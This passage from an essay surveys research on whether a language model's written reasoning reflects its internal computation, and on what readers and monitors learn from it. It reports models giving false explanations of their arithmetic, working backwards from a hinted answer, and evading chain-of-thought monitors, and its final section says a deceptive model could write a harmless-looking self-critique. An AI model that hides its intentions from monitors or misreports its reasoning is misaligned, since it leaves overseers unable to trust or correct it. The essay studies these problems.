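share of wrong traces repaired  =  1.9 / 17.5  ≈  11%
```

For the other three models, the same calculation gives 5% to 9%. These figures rest on few cases, but they are close to the low self-critique repair rates implied by Jiang and colleagues' results. A model that can add can easily catch a planted slip such as 3 + 4 = 6, but its own mistakes are more likely to come from something it can't do or has misunderstood.

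The last row of the table is the most relevant to staged prompts. Adding "Wait" after the slip cut hidden corrections on these problems by more than half, which Phan and colleagues attribute to the models fixing the error in the trace itself. An explicit self-critique might likewise lead the model to write out a correction it would otherwise make silently. This is speculative, because adding one word to a trace is different from prompting a separate critique stage. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the same cue slightly increased hidden corrections.

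### Parallel computation told as a sequence

Written steps and internal computation may differ for a more basic reason. Barez and colleagues argue that a model works on many things at once, while its text can present only one sequence of steps. For 24 ÷ 3, different parts of the model might simultaneously recall the answer, recognise the multiplication table for 8 and carry out a division. A written account of long division would leave out most of this. Several routes can also lead to the same answer, which would explain why deleting a written step often doesn't change the answer.

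In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used something like a lookup table, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside other features that did addition. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

The model gave this false explanation after it had answered, so the example doesn't show what would happen if the model wrote the digits and the carry first and then used them to get the result. Another case from the same Anthropic study, also retold by Barez and colleagues, is closer to a staged prompt. The researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. The internal analysis indicated that it had worked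 backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because it would produce 4.

The parallel-computation argument applies best to what happens within a single token. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how models reason over several steps, and some of that research shows steps happening in order even within a token. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Taj Mahal stands, a model may identify India in its early layers and use that to reach New Delhi in later ones. The number of layers limits how many such steps fit into one token. Some problems, such as deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones, need more steps in sequence as they get longer. A model with a fixed number of layers can't solve these in general without writing out intermediate steps.

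Writing gets around the limit because the model can read back what it has written and use the text as working memory. According to Pan and colleagues, researchers have found components, called iteration heads, that look back at earlier output to carry an interim result forward. For instance, when a model counting through a loop is about to write "Step 5", such a head attends to "Step 4".

However, some of the benefit of written reasoning may not depend on what the words mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to use meaningless filler tokens to solve problems they otherwise failed. They also cite experiments in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler, but their model wasn't specifically trained to use it.

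These two lines of evidence are compatible. In the bat-and-ball reply, the line "2x + 1.00 = 1.10" can be a real intermediate result that later tokens depend on. The text may still reveal little about how the model got from that line to x = 0.05, because that happened inside the model, possibly by several routes at once. A staged prompt can let a model store intermediate results in its text without letting it observe what its layers compute.

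### What a readout can show

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Pan and colleagues describe LLaMA-2 models that reliably recalled the intermediate fact in a two-step question but often failed to apply it to the second step. A probe would have found that fact even when the model did not use it. Barez and colleagues describe probing as coarse or correlational, and want researchers to change the activations and see what happens to the answer.

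Forcing an answer has a different weakness, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge, because it pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. An early match with the final answer shows what the model would answer if stopped there, which isn't quite the same as having already decided.

Neither method shows why the model favours an answer. If a probe detects answer B before the model writes any reasoning, B may come from the model's knowledge of the subject or from a professor's opinion in the prompt. The result would be the same in both cases, so a probe for the answer can't show whether the written reasoning is complete.

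Comparing a probe's readout with the text can help to detect misleading reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues propose their probes for this purpose. A trace is suspect if the probe predicts the model's preferred answer with high confidence while the monitor still can't identify it from the text. But they also define performative text by this gap, so they have no independent standard for checking whether the detector is right. The detector would also miss a model that openly commits to an answer at once and gives a false reason for it.

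Barez and colleagues suggest training a separate model to distinguish reasoning that produced an answer from equally plausible reasoning that didn't. They leave open whether such a model would learn anything meaningful about the difference.

None of these experiments used a staged prompt, but the method could be adapted. A researcher could offer 5 cents and 10 cents as options in a bat-and-ball-style puzzle, turn off the reasoning trace, and take a reading at three points:

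| After the question | After "Intuition: 10 cents" | After "Logic" | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 10 cents | 5 cents | The intuition was real and the algebra changed it |
| 5 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents | The model wrote the mistake to fit the format |
| 5 cents | 10 cents | 5 cents | Writing the mistake temporarily swayed the model |

The researcher should train the probe on replies to other prompts, because a probe trained on staged replies could learn that the first number under "Intuition" is usually wrong. Users of closed models can't run this test because they don't have access to the activations.

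## What readers and monitoring systems learn from the written stages

Written stages can be useful even if they don't show how the model reached its answer. A reader might use them to find mistakes in the argument, to predict what the model will say about a similar case, or to notice that it is cheating or deceiving someone. These uses depend on different properties of the text, so the stages could help with one but not another.

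### Finding errors in the stated argument

Readers can check an argument without knowing how the model computed it. For example, they can see that the "Logic" stage is wrong if it includes 3 + 4 = 6. Reasoning text can also help other models solve a problem. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models partial traces from stronger ones on competition maths problems and let them continue. In 88% of the cases where the weaker models got the right answer, they first did so before the trace had stated it, although they could have solved some of these problems unaided.

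People often can't check an argument because they don't know the subject well enough. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) recreated this situation with high school graduates and hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight problems with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

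| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues say in their abstract that traces and post-hoc explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong. In their table, this is true only of the one-sided argument. The full trace helped people overall, because they accepted many more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones. The researchers also call the two-sided text the only version that improved both acceptance rates, but the summary also improved both, by smaller amounts. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the drop from 54.2%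 to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

The two-sided text is the closest thing in this experiment to a self-critique, but another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote it, and it left the verdict to the reader. Readers accepted wrong answers most often when they saw the one-sided argument. A critique stage may affect readers more like that argument, because it usually gives a verdict and most often approves the answer. This is an inference, but it suggests asking the model for the strongest case against its answer, with no verdict.

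Participants also rated whether each trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and their judgments were correct 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6%, and their judgments were correct 66.7% of the time. Finding a trace unhelpful apparently served as a useful warning, but participants had little reason to trust an answer just because its trace seemed helpful.

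*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Named stages might make contradictions, such as one between "Logic" and the answer line, easier to spot, though the prompt may have asked for a disagreement between "Intuition" and "Logic".

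None of these experiments divided the text into named stages, so none tested whether headings help readers find errors. Palod and colleagues varied the kind of explanation, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varied whether the reasoning was correct and how confident it sounded. Headings would probably help readers who can check the working, by showing them where it is.

### Telling which steps mattered

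A reader who finds a mistake will also want to know whether it affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether this is possible from the text alone. They measured the importance of a step by how much it changed the model's chance of reaching the answer it eventually gave:

```
V = chance of that answer just before the step
Q = chance of that answer just after the step

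advantage = Q − V
```

These chances are estimates based on having the model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning. In one geometry problem, the model checked for an error in the setup, and later checked whether it had put a particular point in the wrong place. The first check had no effect, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42, although the two checks sound equally important.

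Du and colleagues called a step *consequential* if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Fewer than 2% of steps were consequential in their main test, which used maths solutions by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode off.

The readers in this study were other language models. The researchers asked four of them to rate the importance of each step on a scale from −1 to 1. The best one scored only about a ninth of the maximum that the noise in the measurements allowed. Training the readers on measured examples helped, but mostly for solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The table covers the 0.5% of steps that the trained readers ranked highest.

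| Final answer | Top-ranked steps that were consequential | Achievable given the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

The good result for wrong answers may be partly due to an easier task. In those solutions, the consequential step was often the line that stated the answer, which is easy to find without understanding the reasoning.

A necessary step can also have an advantage of zero. If the model would get 2 + 3 = 5 right in every continuation, writing it down doesn't change the odds of a correct answer, even if the answer depends on the sum. The scores therefore show which steps change those odds, but not which steps are unnecessary.

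When the small model got the right answer with its reasoning mode off, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were the kinds of step most likely to be consequential, though it seldom wrote them and hadn't been asked to. A prompted critique might also be consequential, but the geometry example suggests that a reader couldn't tell whether it was from how probing it sounds.

The researchers tried a hint test on 100 moral questions with reasoning mode on. When the prompt suggested an answer, 15% of the responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 58% without the hint. The hint had often settled the answer before the model began to write, so in those cases a reader would not have found the decisive step in the model's text.

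People did badly on a related task in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), which tested 80 people with degrees on 50 extracts from traces on school maths problems. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change a later sentence if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody reached 50%, and people with a technical background did no better. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

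However, this test may be harder than what readers face in practice. In one question, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence had given the same distance, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the distance was also in the problem. The correct choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that remark, the model's next sentence began differently, but its solution might not have changed. The participants may have understood reasonably well how the argument fitted together and still failed to predict the model's next sentence.

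Both studies cast doubt on whether readers can identify the important parts of a staged reply by reading it. Headings such as "Logic" and "Self-critique" could make this harder by suggesting that the text under them served those functions.

### Predicting the answer to a related question

An explanation can also be useful if it lets people predict what the model will do next. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too, and if it answers no, the explanation has misled them. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turned this into a test called *counterfactual simulatability*. A good explanation should apply to many new questions and lead to correct predictions of the model's answers.

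The most encouraging results are in Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. Five other models tried to predict the second answer from the first, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

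```
normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

example: (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 33%
```

Every model's explanations helped on average, with normalised gains of 11% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in accuracy. The researchers got similar results with reasoning traces instead of explanations.

They also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, a control that Wang and Atanasova's self-ranked word lists lacked. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. The other four families showed a smaller advantage for the models' own explanations. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that other models lack. But explanations from models with no access to the original model's computation produced around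 90% of the gain, so most of it seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer.

The share of explanations that misled all five predictors ranged from about 6% for the best models to 15% for the weakest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoids active intervention when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Its stated principle sounds clear and general, but would have led a reader to predict that it would not swerve.

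Human readers gained much less in a smaller study. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of yes-or-no questions, before and after seeing its explanation of its answer to the original question.

| | Without the explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

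Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model's behaviour. With explanations, people made about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, too small a difference to be sure of. Their confidence rose much more, though some of that rise may have come from seeing the question a second time.

Model readers improved by about 15 to 30 percentage points in the same study. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the models could apparently decline to predict, which would have lowered their scores when they had no explanation. Still, the gap is large enough that Mayne and colleagues' results may not apply to human readers.

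Hong and Roth compared chains of thought with explanations written after the answer, but only for the model readers. The explanations written after the answer were very slightly more helpful, so writing the reasoning first gave these readers no advantage.

Participants' comments suggest that they tended to predict the model's answer well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. They did worse when it ignored the detail that had changed or included a persuasive detail that didn't affect the answer. A "Logic" stage that states the rule being applied, and what would change the answer, might therefore be more useful than a long derivation. Neither study tested this, or whether a critique stage helps prediction.

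### Noticing misconduct

Developers also monitor reasoning text for signs that a model intends to cheat, deceive or sabotage its work. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues argue that this monitoring is worthwhile because the text, though imperfect, can reveal a model's intentions. Several OpenAI researchers coauthored the paper, which, as Gizmodo reports, called chain of thought valuable but "fragile".

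A monitor can detect cheating from much less than a full explanation of the model's reasoning. As a made-up example, suppose a model cheats on ten tasks and has an independent 30% chance of revealing it in each trace. The chance that at least one trace reveals the cheating is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. This calculation doesn't hold if the model deliberately hides its plans, since it would then tend to hide them every time.

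OpenAI developed 13 evaluations covering 24 environments and found that monitoring a model's internal reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. METR's results with hard hints suggest that this is partly because a model may have to write out a complicated plan to carry it out.

By September 2026, the reasoning trace had become less dependable for monitoring at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its trace, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The system card, as quoted by The Stack, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

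These findings come largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, so they show what it can do more than what it normally does. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text and thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

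OpenAI relies mainly on training the model to behave well and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection. It says the results make it more important to develop ways of auditing models beyond reading their traces. Both positions seem right, because a monitor that misses some misconduct can still add protection, but an absence of warnings is weak evidence that a model is behaving well.

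A staged prompt probably adds little for monitoring. A reasoning model normally writes the stages in its visible answer, and Young found that influences mentioned in the trace were often missing from the answer. A deceptive model could also write a "Self-critique" that reveals nothing suspicious as easily as any other text. If a model has no separate trace, the stages might give a monitor more reasoning to read than a bare answer would. Both judgements are inferences, since none of this monitoring research compared replies with and without named stages.
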